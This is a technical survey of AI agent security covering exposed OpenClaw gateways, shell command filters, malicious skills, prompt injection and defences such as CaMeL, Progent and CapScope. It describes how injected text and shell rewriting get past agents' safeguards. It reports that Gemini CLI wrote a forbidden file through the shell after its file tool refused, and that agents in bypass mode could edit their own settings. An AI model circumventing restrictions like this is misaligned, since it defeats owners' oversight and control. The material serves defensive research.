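### Gateways on the public internet

Many owners have put the gateway directly on the internet, where an attacker can reach it without going through the owner's browser. On 25 January 2026 a security researcher reported hundreds of exposed OpenClaw control interfaces. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, recorded the case as leading to stolen credentials and the execution of commands.

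Larger counts followed within days, and they measured different things. For *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Censys searched its internet scans for control pages with Clawdbot or Moltbot, the product's two earlier names, in the title. The query left out the name OpenClaw, which had appeared on 30 January, so it probably missed the newest installations. Cruz scanned OpenClaw's default port every day and added up the distinct instances. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports a higher total from the company's first 24 hours of scanning, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the exact figure.

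Two later figures are also based on Censys data. One is in CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). The other is in Sabin's *Companies are building with AI* (2026), an Axios report on the study that Censys (2026) released in October.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Count | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Control pages found by title |
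| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Over 30,000 | Distinct instances on the default port, over 13 days |
| Early 2026 | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Instances, on 28,663 internet addresses |
| 31 March | Censys, via CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Live instances that responded to a probe |
| July | Censys, via Sabin | Over 54,000 | Exposed control panels |

The counts in the table were made with methods too different to show a trend. CyberDesserts describes the March figure as a sharp fall from a February peak, even though it is higher than all the earlier counts in the table. It is safest to conclude only that tens of thousands of gateways were reachable both in early 2026 and in July. At least one product of the same kind was more exposed than OpenClaw. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 267,915 servers with AI-related software, of which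 113,926 ran n8n, an automation platform that stores the credentials of the services it connects.

An attacker who can reach a gateway can't always get into it. Most of the instances that Censys found in January still required a token. But Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted a single letter as a token, and that versions from before the final name change could run without authentication. SecurityScorecard judged 35.4% of the instances it observed to be vulnerable, though Infosecurity Magazine gives the company's figure as 63%. Cruz quotes the operators of a decoy server who saw the first probes within minutes. The more skilled intruders ignored the model and tried the gateway's WebSocket interface directly.

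The sources also disagree about whose fault the exposure was. Censys says OpenClaw listens only on the local machine by default, while SecurityScorecard, as reported by Techzine, says it listened on every network interface by default. Cruz describes a setup step where the owner chooses between local access, the wider network and a private network, which suggests that many owners chose exposure for convenience. When remote access then failed, they saw an error message naming the setting that would weaken the check.

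### What each defence stops

One of several old defences that are easy to set up is to replace the network port with a Unix socket, a connection point that appears as a file on the machine. File permissions control which accounts may open it, and the service can find out from the kernel which account and process have connected. Web pages can't open a Unix socket, but phones and other remote clients can't either, so an agent that has remote clients still needs a network service.

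| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication by default, with a long random token | Web pages and local programs without the token | Anyone who steals or reads the token |
| Origin check | Pages from other sites | Local programs, which can send any header they like |
| Host check | DNS rebinding | Pages that call the service by its real name, and local programs |
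| Unix socket with caller identity | Web pages, other machines and other accounts | Programs under the owner's own account |
| Short-lived token with a narrow scope | Use after expiry or for other purposes | Misuse within the scope until it expires |
| Separate control plane | Task clients that try to change the limits | Harmful tasks that the limits allow |
| Browser permission for local requests | Silent connections from web pages | Users who click "Allow", and programs outside the browser |

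A token is only as safe as the place where the client keeps it. In March 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* reported that OpenClaw's Mac app had put the gateway's token and password into the dashboard's web address, and that the dashboard then saved the token in browser storage that scripts could read. According to CVELogic's *OpenClaw's dashboard leaked gateway auth material via browser URL/query and localStorage*, the repaired dashboard keeps the token only in memory for the current tab, and the password no longer appears in the address.

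Narrow tokens could have limited all of these leaks. A phone app's token might let the app send messages and read replies for an hour, while changing the sandbox would require a second credential that never enters a browser. The gateway also has to keep checking permissions, because a task may outlast the permission that started it. That was one lesson of an audit of OpenClaw by the security firm Trail of Bits, which confirmed 24 flaws, none critical. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), the recurring problems included permissions that got lost as a request passed through several steps, and checks on one resource followed by an action on another.

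### Browser limits in late 2026

Browser makers have begun to restrict web pages' access to local services. Under a scheme called local network access, the browser asks the user before a public site can contact a local address. MDN describes separate permissions for the loopback address and for other devices on the network. Google (2025) released a first version for testing in Chrome 138, and the University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission* reports that the prompt reached ordinary users with Chrome 142.

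That version did not cover WebSockets. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) announced that they would be covered on 19 February, almost three weeks after depthfirst published its OpenClaw attack, which used a WebSocket. Google's *Chrome 147* (2026) dates the change to 7 April. Firefox followed later. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes a gradual rollout in desktop versions 151 to 153, with Android to come, and CyberInsider reports that version 154 extended coverage to WebSockets.

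Safari was further behind. In July 2026, Gower (2026) proposed code for its engine, WebKit, that would check the address a request had actually reached, including after a redirect. This kind of check can also catch DNS rebinding, because it tests the final address rather than the name. However, Gower (2026) wrote in *Widen IPAddressSpace to distinguish loopback from other local addresses* that enforcement would need to treat loopback more permissively than other local addresses. Agents usually listen on loopback, so they would get the weaker protection.

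The prompts would have stopped only part of the OpenClaw attack. Chrome still lets a site open a local page in a full window or tab, and the scheme restricts only connections into the local network. A prepared link could still have opened the dashboard, which could then have sent its token to the attacker. The user would have seen a prompt only when the attacker's page tried to connect back to the gateway.

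## Why is shell access hard to restrict?

An attacker who gets through the gateway or misleads the model gains the most if the agent has a shell, a program that reads commands and starts other programs. Coding agents use the shell to build and test software, install packages and search files, so removing it would prevent much of their work.

### A tool that accepts a whole program

Shell access is hard to restrict because a shell tool's argument is a program. A fixed tool takes a few arguments with known meanings, so the harness can check them before the tool runs. For example, it can compare the path given to a file-reading tool with a list of permitted folders. A shell command can contain variables, loops and conditions, pass one program's output to another, or write a new program and run it. To check the command properly, the harness would have to predict what it will do, and no method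 can predict this for every program.

The shell runs with the owner's authority, so on a developer's laptop it can usually reach the keys for logging in to servers and the passwords for cloud services. It can also reach other running programs. Li and colleagues found that under all three coding agents they tested, one process could read the environment variables of the same user's other processes. Programs often keep secret keys in these variables. When they asked the model to read such a secret, it printed the value in 9 of 15 runs.

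Despite the risk, developers let agents run standard system programs for practical reasons. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) explains that these programs run much faster than reimplementations and that years of use have exposed their bugs. Reusing them also gives developers less code to maintain and lets them release features sooner.

### Why filters on command text fail

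Many agents check commands against lists before the shell runs them. A denylist blocks commands that match certain patterns, and an allowlist lets certain commands run without approval. Commands on neither list go to the user or an automatic reviewer for approval.

Command filters usually check the text that the model wrote, but the shell changes that text before acting on it. It removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, and runs nested commands to insert their output. These changes can determine which program starts and with which arguments, so the shell may run a forbidden program whose name never appeared in the original text. To prevent this, a filter would have to repeat every step the shell takes, and some of those steps depend on files and variables that can change before the command runs.

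*GuardFall*, published by the security company Adversa AI in June 2026, surveys eleven popular open-source agents. The researchers directly tested the command filters of agents that had them. Some test commands relied on how the shell rewrites its input, and some encoded the harmful part so that only a later step would reveal it. Others were undisguised calls to ordinary utilities that delete or overwrite files when given certain options. The researchers also ran live attacks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, planting instructions in project files and tool results and then checking whether a marker file had changed.

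| Protection | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns matched against the raw text | Hermes, OpenCode, Goose | OpenCode's filter missed 16 of 16 test commands and Goose's 22 of 23; Hermes failed on every class of command |
| Text split into words before matching | Cline (optional filter), Roo Code | Missed 2 of 13 and 4 of 18 |
| Approval by the user, with no automatic filter | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once commands run automatically |
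| Container around the commands | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Protected the host by default, but not in local mode, which removes the container |
| Parsing in several steps | Continue | None of 21 test commands could run without permission |

Ten of the eleven agents were vulnerable, but for very different reasons. OpenCode's filter failed while it was switched on, whereas the two agents with containers failed only after someone had removed the container. For an attack to succeed, the model also had to issue the harmful command. Claude refused a direct request to delete a file, but issued the same command when it appeared as a routine step in a project's build instructions. The agent also had to be running commands without asking for approval, which is common in automated build systems. For at least one agent, a hostile project could turn this setting on through its own settings file.

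In live tests of Continue's default mode, the agent's command filter blocked each of the 24 commands or asked for permission to run it. Continue's command-line version also has an automatic mode that ignores these permission requests, and in that mode 18 of the 24 commands ran or would have run. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that Continue blocked every tested bypass, but this is true only of the default mode.

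Closed products, which Adversa AI did not test, have had similar flaws. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites CVE-2025-66032, which let commands get past Claude Code's check for read-only commands.

### Permitted programs that start others

Many ordinary programs can start other programs, so a filter can parse a command correctly and still classify it wrongly. OpenClaw keeps an allowlist of programs, but before version 2026.2.22 it did not check programs launched through certain wrappers. An unlisted program could therefore run if its wrapper was on the list. The remedy is to unwrap the command and check the program inside.

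GCVE's *CVE-2026-27566* (2026) records this flaw and lists no known exploitation. VulnCheck scored its severity at 7.1 out of 10, assuming no loss of confidentiality, while NIST scored it at 8.8, assuming a high loss. NIST's assumption seems more realistic, since an attacker who can run unlisted programs can usually read files as well as change them.

Unwrapping a command doesn't help when the permitted program is itself dangerous. Search and version-control tools have many options, a few of which start another program or write a file. Trail of Bits used such options to run its own code on three popular agents it did not name, using one prompt for each. One agent allowed a test runner without restricting its options. Another agent's developers had blocked the best-known dangerous options but missed some in two other permitted programs, which together could create a file and run it.

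A denylist doesn't block commands that its writer forgot to include. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They looked at seven file operations, such as reading, copying and deleting. If a list blocked at least one command for an operation, they searched for other commands with the same effect. They used a language model to propose candidates from the programs' manuals, then ran each one in a sandbox to confirm the result.

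Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists missed at least one command that could perform it. Blocking file reads completely would have required adding an average of 217 commands, compared with only three for changes to file permissions. Less popular programs were more likely to be missing, as were programs with several uses, which some authors may have left out because developers need them. The true gaps are probably larger, since the model could also overlook commands.

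Chen and Lin used the commands each list already blocked to infer what its author wanted to block. An incomplete list may be enough for an author who only wanted to prevent a common mistake, but it won't stop an attacker if it misses one command the attacker could use.

### A check in one tool leaves the others open

The shell can also bypass a check that works in another tool. Li and colleagues asked each of their three agents to write a marker file outside its workspace, the folder it was supposed to work in. The attempts used the file tool, the shell, a path that led out of the folder, and a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location.

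In bypass mode, which skips approval, a shell command reached the forbidden location under all three agents (Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Codex CLI). Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes there by every path, even in bypass mode, while the file tools of Claude Code and Codex CLI did not block them in that mode. In their more restrictive modes, Codex CLI relied on a sandbox enforced by the operating system's kernel, and Claude Code relied on asking the user.

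In all five runs with Gemini CLI, the real model wrote the file through the shell without any prompting from an attacker. In four of them, it did so after the file tool had refused. The experimenters had asked for the file, so the model was finding another way to finish its task. An owner who saw only the refusal in a log would wrongly conclude that the restriction had worked.

Network access had the same gap. The built-in fetch tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address of an internal server, but a shell command could reach the server under both agents and under Codex CLI. With the real model, Codex CLI's agent reached the server in five of five runs and Gemini CLI's in one. Claude Code's agent never tried. One likely reason for the difference is that Codex CLI has no built-in fetch tool, so the shell is the obvious choice.

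In bypass mode, all three agents could also write to their own settings files. Gemini CLI could do this in its intermediate "edits" mode too. These results held in all five runs of each combination of agent and mode. Li and colleagues did not show that the agents adopted the changes. But agents load such files at the start of a session, so a single session in bypass mode might weaken the limits on later ones.

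These experiments suggest that a limit should apply to the process that runs a command and to every process it starts, regardless of which tool launched the command. The kernel can enforce this limit because, by the time a program tries to open a file, the shell has finished rewriting the command and the request is for a particular file. The kernel can refuse that request without interpreting the original command. The agent must also be unable to change the settings that define the limit.

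Codex CLI combines a command filter with a sandbox. *From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes how rules first compare the beginning of a command with known patterns. A user or an automatic reviewer then approves the command if necessary, and it runs in the sandbox. If the rules miss a dangerous command, the sandbox can still prevent it from writing outside the project.

Limits on a process and its children don't cover services outside the sandbox, such as Docker. If the process can contact one of these services, it may be able to get the service to do things the process isn't allowed to do itself, making the service a confused deputy. The sandbox therefore also has to restrict which services its programs can contact.

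### Four ways to let an agent run commands

Developers can narrow what the model may request, inspect each request, or confine whatever runs.

| Approach | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow structured tools | Actions for which no tool exists | A tool may pass unsafe input to the program behind it | The agent can't do tasks that nobody planned for |
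| Argument lists without a shell | Rewriting and chaining of commands | Permitted programs may have dangerous options | The agent can't combine programs in one command |
| Parsing before permission | Many disguised or plainly dangerous commands | The parser may miss unusual options or harm spread over several commands | Harmless commands cause extra prompts |
| Free shell in a sandbox | Changes outside the sandbox | Commands can damage or steal whatever is inside | Work that needs the rest of the machine requires extra setup |

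Flaws in a narrow tool's code can still make it unsafe. In the third attack by Trail of Bits, a file-search tool placed the model's search text directly among a program's arguments. The program treated the text as an option and ran a file. The fix is to put a standard marker before the text, so that the program treats nothing after it as an option. The firm considers narrow tools significantly better than lists of safe commands, but recommends a sandbox above both.

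With an argument list, the harness starts one program directly and passes it each argument separately. No shell interprets the text, so quotation marks and variables have no special meaning. This removes the problem that defeated OpenCode's filter. But the program's own options can still be dangerous, and most of the systems Trail of Bits examined already ran commands without a shell.

Continue parses a command before deciding whether to allow it. Its filter splits the text into words as the shell would, looks for variables, checks nested commands separately, and checks whether any output goes to a program that would execute it. It then compares the command with a list of destructive ones. Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could reproduce the design in two days. However, harmless variables, or a date in a folder's name, can trigger a prompt several times in a session, which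 tempts users to switch to the automatic mode that undid the protection.

CARE, a research system, also parses each command, then scores it by what the program does, which files it touches and whether it matches known attacks. It sends only borderline cases to a language model. When Liu and colleagues tested it on 549 commands, it caught 75.9% of the 220 dangerous ones and blocked 3 of the 329 safe ones. A basic filter with 22 patterns caught 17.3% of the dangerous commands and blocked no safe ones. CARE barely reduced usefulness on a separate set of harmless tasks, where a model solved 57.0% with CARE and 57.3% without it.

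About a quarter of the dangerous commands still got through. In another test, a model wrote 600 attack commands, and 37.3% of them ran successfully in a container despite a faster version of CARE that uses no language model. CARE also checks each command separately, so it may miss an attack that writes a file with one command and runs it with the next. Liu and colleagues present CARE as an addition to a sandbox, which fits these results.

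### The case for a free shell

Some developers argue that narrow tools make agents worse at their work. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* describes d0, an internal agent that answers questions about the company's data. The old version had 17 tools for jobs such as searching the database's structure and checking queries. The new one had two, a shell in a sandbox and a tool that ran database queries. The old version succeeded on four of five test questions and the new one on all five, while the average time fell from 275 to 77 seconds. Vercel concluded that it had built choices into its specialised tools that the model could make better itself.

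Five questions are too few to establish a difference in success rates, and Vercel sells the sandbox it used. Larger comparisons offer some support. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared agents on business software. On the ServiceNow platform, agents with 83 narrow tools completed only 11.5% to 18.5% of tasks, because many tasks needed actions that the tools didn't offer. Agents with a terminal gave the best balance of cost and performance. But on the ERPNext platform, agents with just seven tools came closest to matching the other kinds of agent, so a larger set of tools isn't necessarily more useful.

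The shell may help agents more by saving tokens than by making tool calls more reliable. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), agents doing simulated office work used 9,000 tokens per task on tool calls when they had only a shell and 19,600 when they had only structured tools. Their calls succeeded at about the same rate, 92.1% with the shell and 93.3% with structured tools. The shell probably used fewer tokens partly because a single command can repeat an operation many times.

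*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which tested seven harnesses with five models on one software task, gives a reason for caution about all such comparisons. Even with no MCP tools attached, five widely used harnesses cost 5 to 28 times as much as the other two. In harnesses that supported both MCP tools and the command line, the two interfaces failed about equally often. A team that replaces its tools and its harness together, as Vercel largely did, can't tell which change helped.

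Adversa AI objects that a sandbox only changes what commands can damage and doesn't check the commands themselves. If a developer puts a real project and real cloud passwords inside it, an attacker can already reach the most valuable things. The company therefore prefers a parser like Continue's for agents that work directly on a developer's machine. Its objection is a good reason to keep passwords out of the sandbox, but it only weakly supports relying on a parser, because Continue's filter still misses some nested commands and destructive options.

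Developers can also limit the files and programs a shell can reach. Vercel's *Introducing bash tool for filesystem based context retrieval* describes a tool that runs shell commands on files held only in memory, with a full sandbox for agents that need real programs. In d0, the sandbox contained descriptions of the company's data, and the agent had to use a separate query tool to read the data itself, so the harness could check each query without interpreting shell commands.

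## What risks come with outside tools and the text they return?

A narrow tool such as d0's query tool limits what an agent can do, but the text it returns still enters the model's message list. Most tools come from someone other than the agent's owner. Anthropic therefore sees two risks in every outside resource. Its code may compromise the machine, as any software package might, and the text it returns may carry a prompt injection.

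### Safe code can deliver hostile text

Software teams have long guarded against hostile code by reading the source, verifying the publisher's signature, and pinning the version, which means installing one fixed release and refusing automatic updates. None of these steps checks what the tool will fetch once it is running. In Anthropic's example, a GitHub connector passes its malware checks and then loads a poisoned README, the introductory page of a software project. The connector works as its developers intended, but it copies the page into the model's input, where a stranger's text can influence the next tool call. An email tool has the same weakness, since anyone who knows the owner's address can add text to the inbox.

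In Anthropic's coding and office agents, tool calls go through proxies that can inspect a result before the model reads it. A small, fast model can do the inspection, although it adds delay and misses some attacks. The company prefers this to checking logs afterwards because once a poisoned result has led an agent to send data away, the log shows only a successful call that the agent had permission to make. Limiting what the tool can do reduces the damage from a missed attack. For example, injected instructions cannot make an agent delete records through a read-only database connection.

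Hostile text can also introduce hostile code. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) cites CVE-2025-54135, a flaw in the code editor Cursor. Injected text led the editor's agent to create an MCP configuration, which let attackers run their own code on the machine. The agent could write the file that determines which tools start, so the general fix is to deny the agent write access to that file.

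### Local and remote tools

An owner can read the code of a local tool and pin its version, but a remote tool, such as an MCP server hosted by another company, can change at any time after the owner approves it. Anthropic keeps reviewing the connectors in its directory and advises treating all others as untrusted. It suggests trying a new connector on fake data first, in an environment where a hostile tool could do little harm.

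Local tools are easier to inspect, but they have more direct access to the owner's files. Li and colleagues compare MCP servers to device drivers, which extend an operating system. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, executes code inside a virtual machine. Its local MCP servers used to run there too, but Anthropic moved them onto the host, partly because updates to the virtual machine caused problems for them and partly because some had to work with programs outside it. The company now treats these servers like any other software a user installs. A hostile local server can therefore attack the host directly, whereas a remote server receives only what the agent sends it.

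### Descriptions that act as instructions

A tool's description is in the system prompt, so it can influence the model before the model calls the tool. In a tool poisoning attack, the description includes instructions that serve an attacker. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an early study that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of MCP servers. A harness can guard against later changes by storing the description the owner approved and asking for approval again whenever the server sends a different one.

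Skills carry a greater risk of this kind because they consist mainly of instructions. The agent first reads a short summary of each installed skill, loads the full text when a task matches, and runs any bundled scripts if the text requires them. Once the user has approved a skill, it can read and write files, download code and open network connections without further approval. Liu and colleagues call the difference between what users approve and what a skill does the consent gap. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated this gap with a skill that was advertised as a tool for making animated images but could silently download and run ransomware.

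An attacker can also disguise malicious actions as part of the agent's task. *MalSkillBench* (2026) points out that a skill can present stealing a password as setting up a login, or collecting private files as synchronising context. A user who expects the agent to log in somewhere has little reason to object.

### How many skills are malicious?

Published figures range from a small fraction of one percent to about a fifth, mainly because researchers counted different things. Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and scanned the 31,132 left after removing duplicates, deleted projects and other unsuitable entries. The scanner found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them and patterns that strongly suggest malice in 5.2%. In a hand-labelled sample, 86.7% of its alarms were correct, and it caught 82.5% of the real problems. But the scanner could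 not reliably distinguish an attack from careless programming. It also rated severity by the type of pattern, so nobody had confirmed that the skills in the 5.2% were malicious.

Studies that looked for confirmed attacks found much lower rates. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) judged skills by how they behaved. In *MalSkills* (2026), two researchers reviewed every skill the scanner had flagged. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) separated skills that hide a harmful purpose from those that announce it, some of which are security testing tools. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) examined an old copy of ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills.

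| Source | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 confirmed | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | 400 confirmed | 0.27% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 with a hidden purpose | 0.06% |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | A past version of ClawHub | 76 confirmed | Not given |
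| *MalSkillBench* | Public ClawHub repositories | 703 collected | Not given |

These shares are probably too low, since a study can only confirm what its scanner flags and the marketplace has not already deleted. They are also averages over a very uneven market. One actor was behind 54.1% of the activity in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, and most of the 703 skills in *MalSkillBench* came from a few large campaigns. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that attackers had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry, which implies that it held only about 4,000 skills at the time. According to Pirch and colleagues, marketplaces now offer more than a million, so the 20% figure is weak evidence about the market as a whole.

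Marketplaces scan the skills they publish, with mixed results. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Most of these must be false alarms, given the rates of confirmed attacks. Yet *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on the same three marketplaces. A scan of one package can also miss an attack split across two, in which a harmless-looking skill tells the agent to download a malicious one. Reporting skills does help, as the marketplaces removed all 157 that *Do Not Mention This to the User* reported.

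### Project files that took effect before the user agreed

Users of coding agents can load hostile instructions without installing anything. A software project may include settings for the agent, such as hooks, commands that the harness runs automatically at certain points. When a user opens an unfamiliar project in Claude Code, the program asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project's code run before the user had answered. In the most direct case, a developer copied a project to review a proposed change, and Claude Code read the project's settings during startup and ran an attacker's hook.

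Anthropic fixed all three flaws by delaying both the reading and the execution of project settings until the user accepts the prompt. If it had delayed only the execution, the program would still have parsed an attacker's file before the user accepted. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its settings as they would treat requests from the internet.

At the prompt, the user must still accept or reject everything in the folder at once. If the user accepts, the agent may automatically load an instruction file from the project, and it will read other files as it works. A developer who trusts a colleague's project may not realise that accepting the prompt also means trusting every comment and document that outside contributors have added.

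### A reader without tools

Several designs assume that hostile text will reach a model and mislead it, and they try to prevent the misled model from choosing the agent's actions. In 2023, for example, Simon Willison proposed a design with two models. A planning model receives the user's request, decides what to do and never sees untrusted text. A reading model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. An injection can corrupt what the reading model writes, but that model can't send an email or delete a file.

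CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), turns this idea into a complete system. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the planning model writes a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may use it. Before every tool call, it runs policy functions that can refuse the call based on these tags.

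Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, use the example of finding meeting notes in Google Drive and sending a summary to a named employee. Suppose the employee is Dana and the user has supplied her address. In simplified form, the planning model might write this program:

```
notes = find_document("Monday planning meeting")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these notes", notes)
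send_email(to="dana@example.com", body=summary)
```

The task then proceeds as follows.

1. The planning model writes the program from the user's request and the tool descriptions. It has seen no documents.
2. The interpreter calls the Drive tool and stores the result as `notes`, with a tag for its source and permitted readers. The planning model doesn't receive the text.
3. The interpreter gives the notes to the reading model. If they contain an instruction to forward private files to a stranger, the reading model may repeat it in the summary, but it can't carry it out.
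4. The interpreter stores the summary. Its tag keeps the restrictions of the notes from which it came.
5. Before the email leaves, a policy checks that Dana may read everything that went into the summary. If she may, the interpreter sends it.

The attacker can't add a second email, because the program has no line that sends one, but they can still make the summary false. If the program had to take Dana's address from the notes, the attacker could also change the recipient without altering the program. A fixed program is not enough by itself, so the policy check in step 5 exists for cases like this.

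### How well CaMeL works

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on an extended version of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel and office work. They divided the tools among several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. They had configured no data policies, so the reduction came from the fixed programs alone. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had passed untrusted text to another as an instruction.

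Most of the improvement came from two older models. Attack success fell from 36.1% to 0.5% with GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks were therefore too weak to show how much protection CaMeL adds for the strongest models, and a determined attacker would try more effective attacks.

CaMeL lowered the success rate on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for groups of agents, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Sometimes only a tool's result showed that the task needed another step, and the program had no branch for it.

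*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby, Gordon and Sands, also identifies several gaps in CaMeL's tracking, including one involving branches a program does not take. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" if the notes mention a deadline. If they don't, the value stays "no" and keeps its trusted tag, even though it now reveals that the notes mention no deadline. A verified interpreter could close this gap. However, Garby and colleagues had to relax their own system's defences for some of the benchmark's tasks. Their system requires programmers to mark each such exception explicitly.

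An interpreter cannot correct a poisoned tool description, because the planning model reads the descriptions directly. CaMeL's guarantee depends on those descriptions being trustworthy. They also have to be more detailed than usual, because the planning model must know each result's exact format in advance. Owners who use CaMeL therefore still need to review and pin their tools.

### Rules for each task

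*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual agent loop, in which one model reads everything, and puts rules between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may receive, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as results arrive. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether a change would permit any new calls. The system applies a change at once if it only narrows the rules, but needs approval to widen them.

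In one example of Progent's use, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails on Slack, a chat service, so the model proposes rules for three more tools, which someone has to approve. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules narrow to allow messages to that account only. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent then posts its summary. CaMeL would have difficulty with this task because its planning model never sees Alice's email and so can't plan the steps her list requires.

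With GPT-4o, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On the ASB benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, and Shi and colleagues accepted all of these automatically to imitate a careless user. This made the test harder, but it also removed the user approval that the design's guarantee depends on. The low attack rates therefore depended on the judgement of the model that wrote the rules, which an injection could in principle corrupt. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every change that loosened them, no attack succeeded.

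*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same concern about changes that a poisoned result might prompt. It adds that people make mistakes when writing rules by hand, and that Progent doesn't address attacks that only falsify the agent's answer.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, judge an action by everything that may have influenced it. Their system, FORGE, records each message, tool call and result, and links it to the later events that may depend on it. One of its rules, written in logical notation, is:

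deny(*a*) if external(*a*) ∧ tainted(*a*) ∧ secret(*a*)

This blocks an action *a* that sends something outside and depends on both untrusted text and secret data. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, so the label follows the data through any number of steps. Secrecy spreads in the same way. Checking an email tool's arguments in isolation would not be enough, because the same call could be harmless in one task and a leak in another.

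The strictness of the policy greatly affects how much work the agent can finish. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. One, from the earlier system FIDES, forbids important actions once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. The other, a provenance policy, checks whether the user asked for the particular action and where its target came from. As a simple defence in the prompt, every agent in the table also received the user's request again after each set of tool results.

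| Additional defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Model selects the permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The provenance policy completed almost twice as many tasks as the FIDES policy with nearly the same security, but it still reduced task completion by 21 percentage points when there was no attack. Selecting the tools in advance preserved more of the agent's usefulness but let through over three times as many attacks. These figures aren't comparable with Progent's because the undefended agents in the two studies had very different attack success rates.

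Someone has to write FORGE's policy before the task begins. FORGE also checks only actions that pass through the software its developers have attached it to. Code that opens a network connection by another route bypasses those checks, and a shell gives an agent many such routes.

### Shell work and plans fixed in advance

A common objection to these designs is that they suit email and banking better than programming. When a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test, nobody yet knows which file is at fault. The agent must read an error message before choosing its next command, and that message is untrusted text. CaMeL's program can branch, but the planning model must write each branch in advance. The objection is sound for designs that fix the sequence of steps, as the failures on AssetOpsBench suggest. Two newer designs let the agent choose its steps freely and restrict something else.

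CapScope, a system built by Bouras and colleagues, fixes an agent's permissions before the agent opens any file. A separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. The harness stores the resulting permissions outside the model's context, and later text can't extend them. Each agent receives only the permissions its own step requires. In the researchers' example, a test prints a fake notice that tells the agent to replace a signing key with an attacker's. The agent that runs the tests reads the notice but has no permission to edit source code, so the change fails.

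The researchers compared CapScope with three less restrictive setups on five Python repair tasks, placing a prompt injection in five kinds of text, such as documentation, comments and test output. The agent carried out the injected action in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope and in 33 to 47 of 75 with each of the other setups. CapScope completed 68 of 75 repairs and the others completed 68 to 72, a small loss, though the test covered only five tasks. CapScope doesn't keep data secret, and an injection can still misuse any permission held by the agent that reads it. A permitted command can also run hostile code from the project, for example when a test program loads the project's modules, so CapScope still needs a sandbox.

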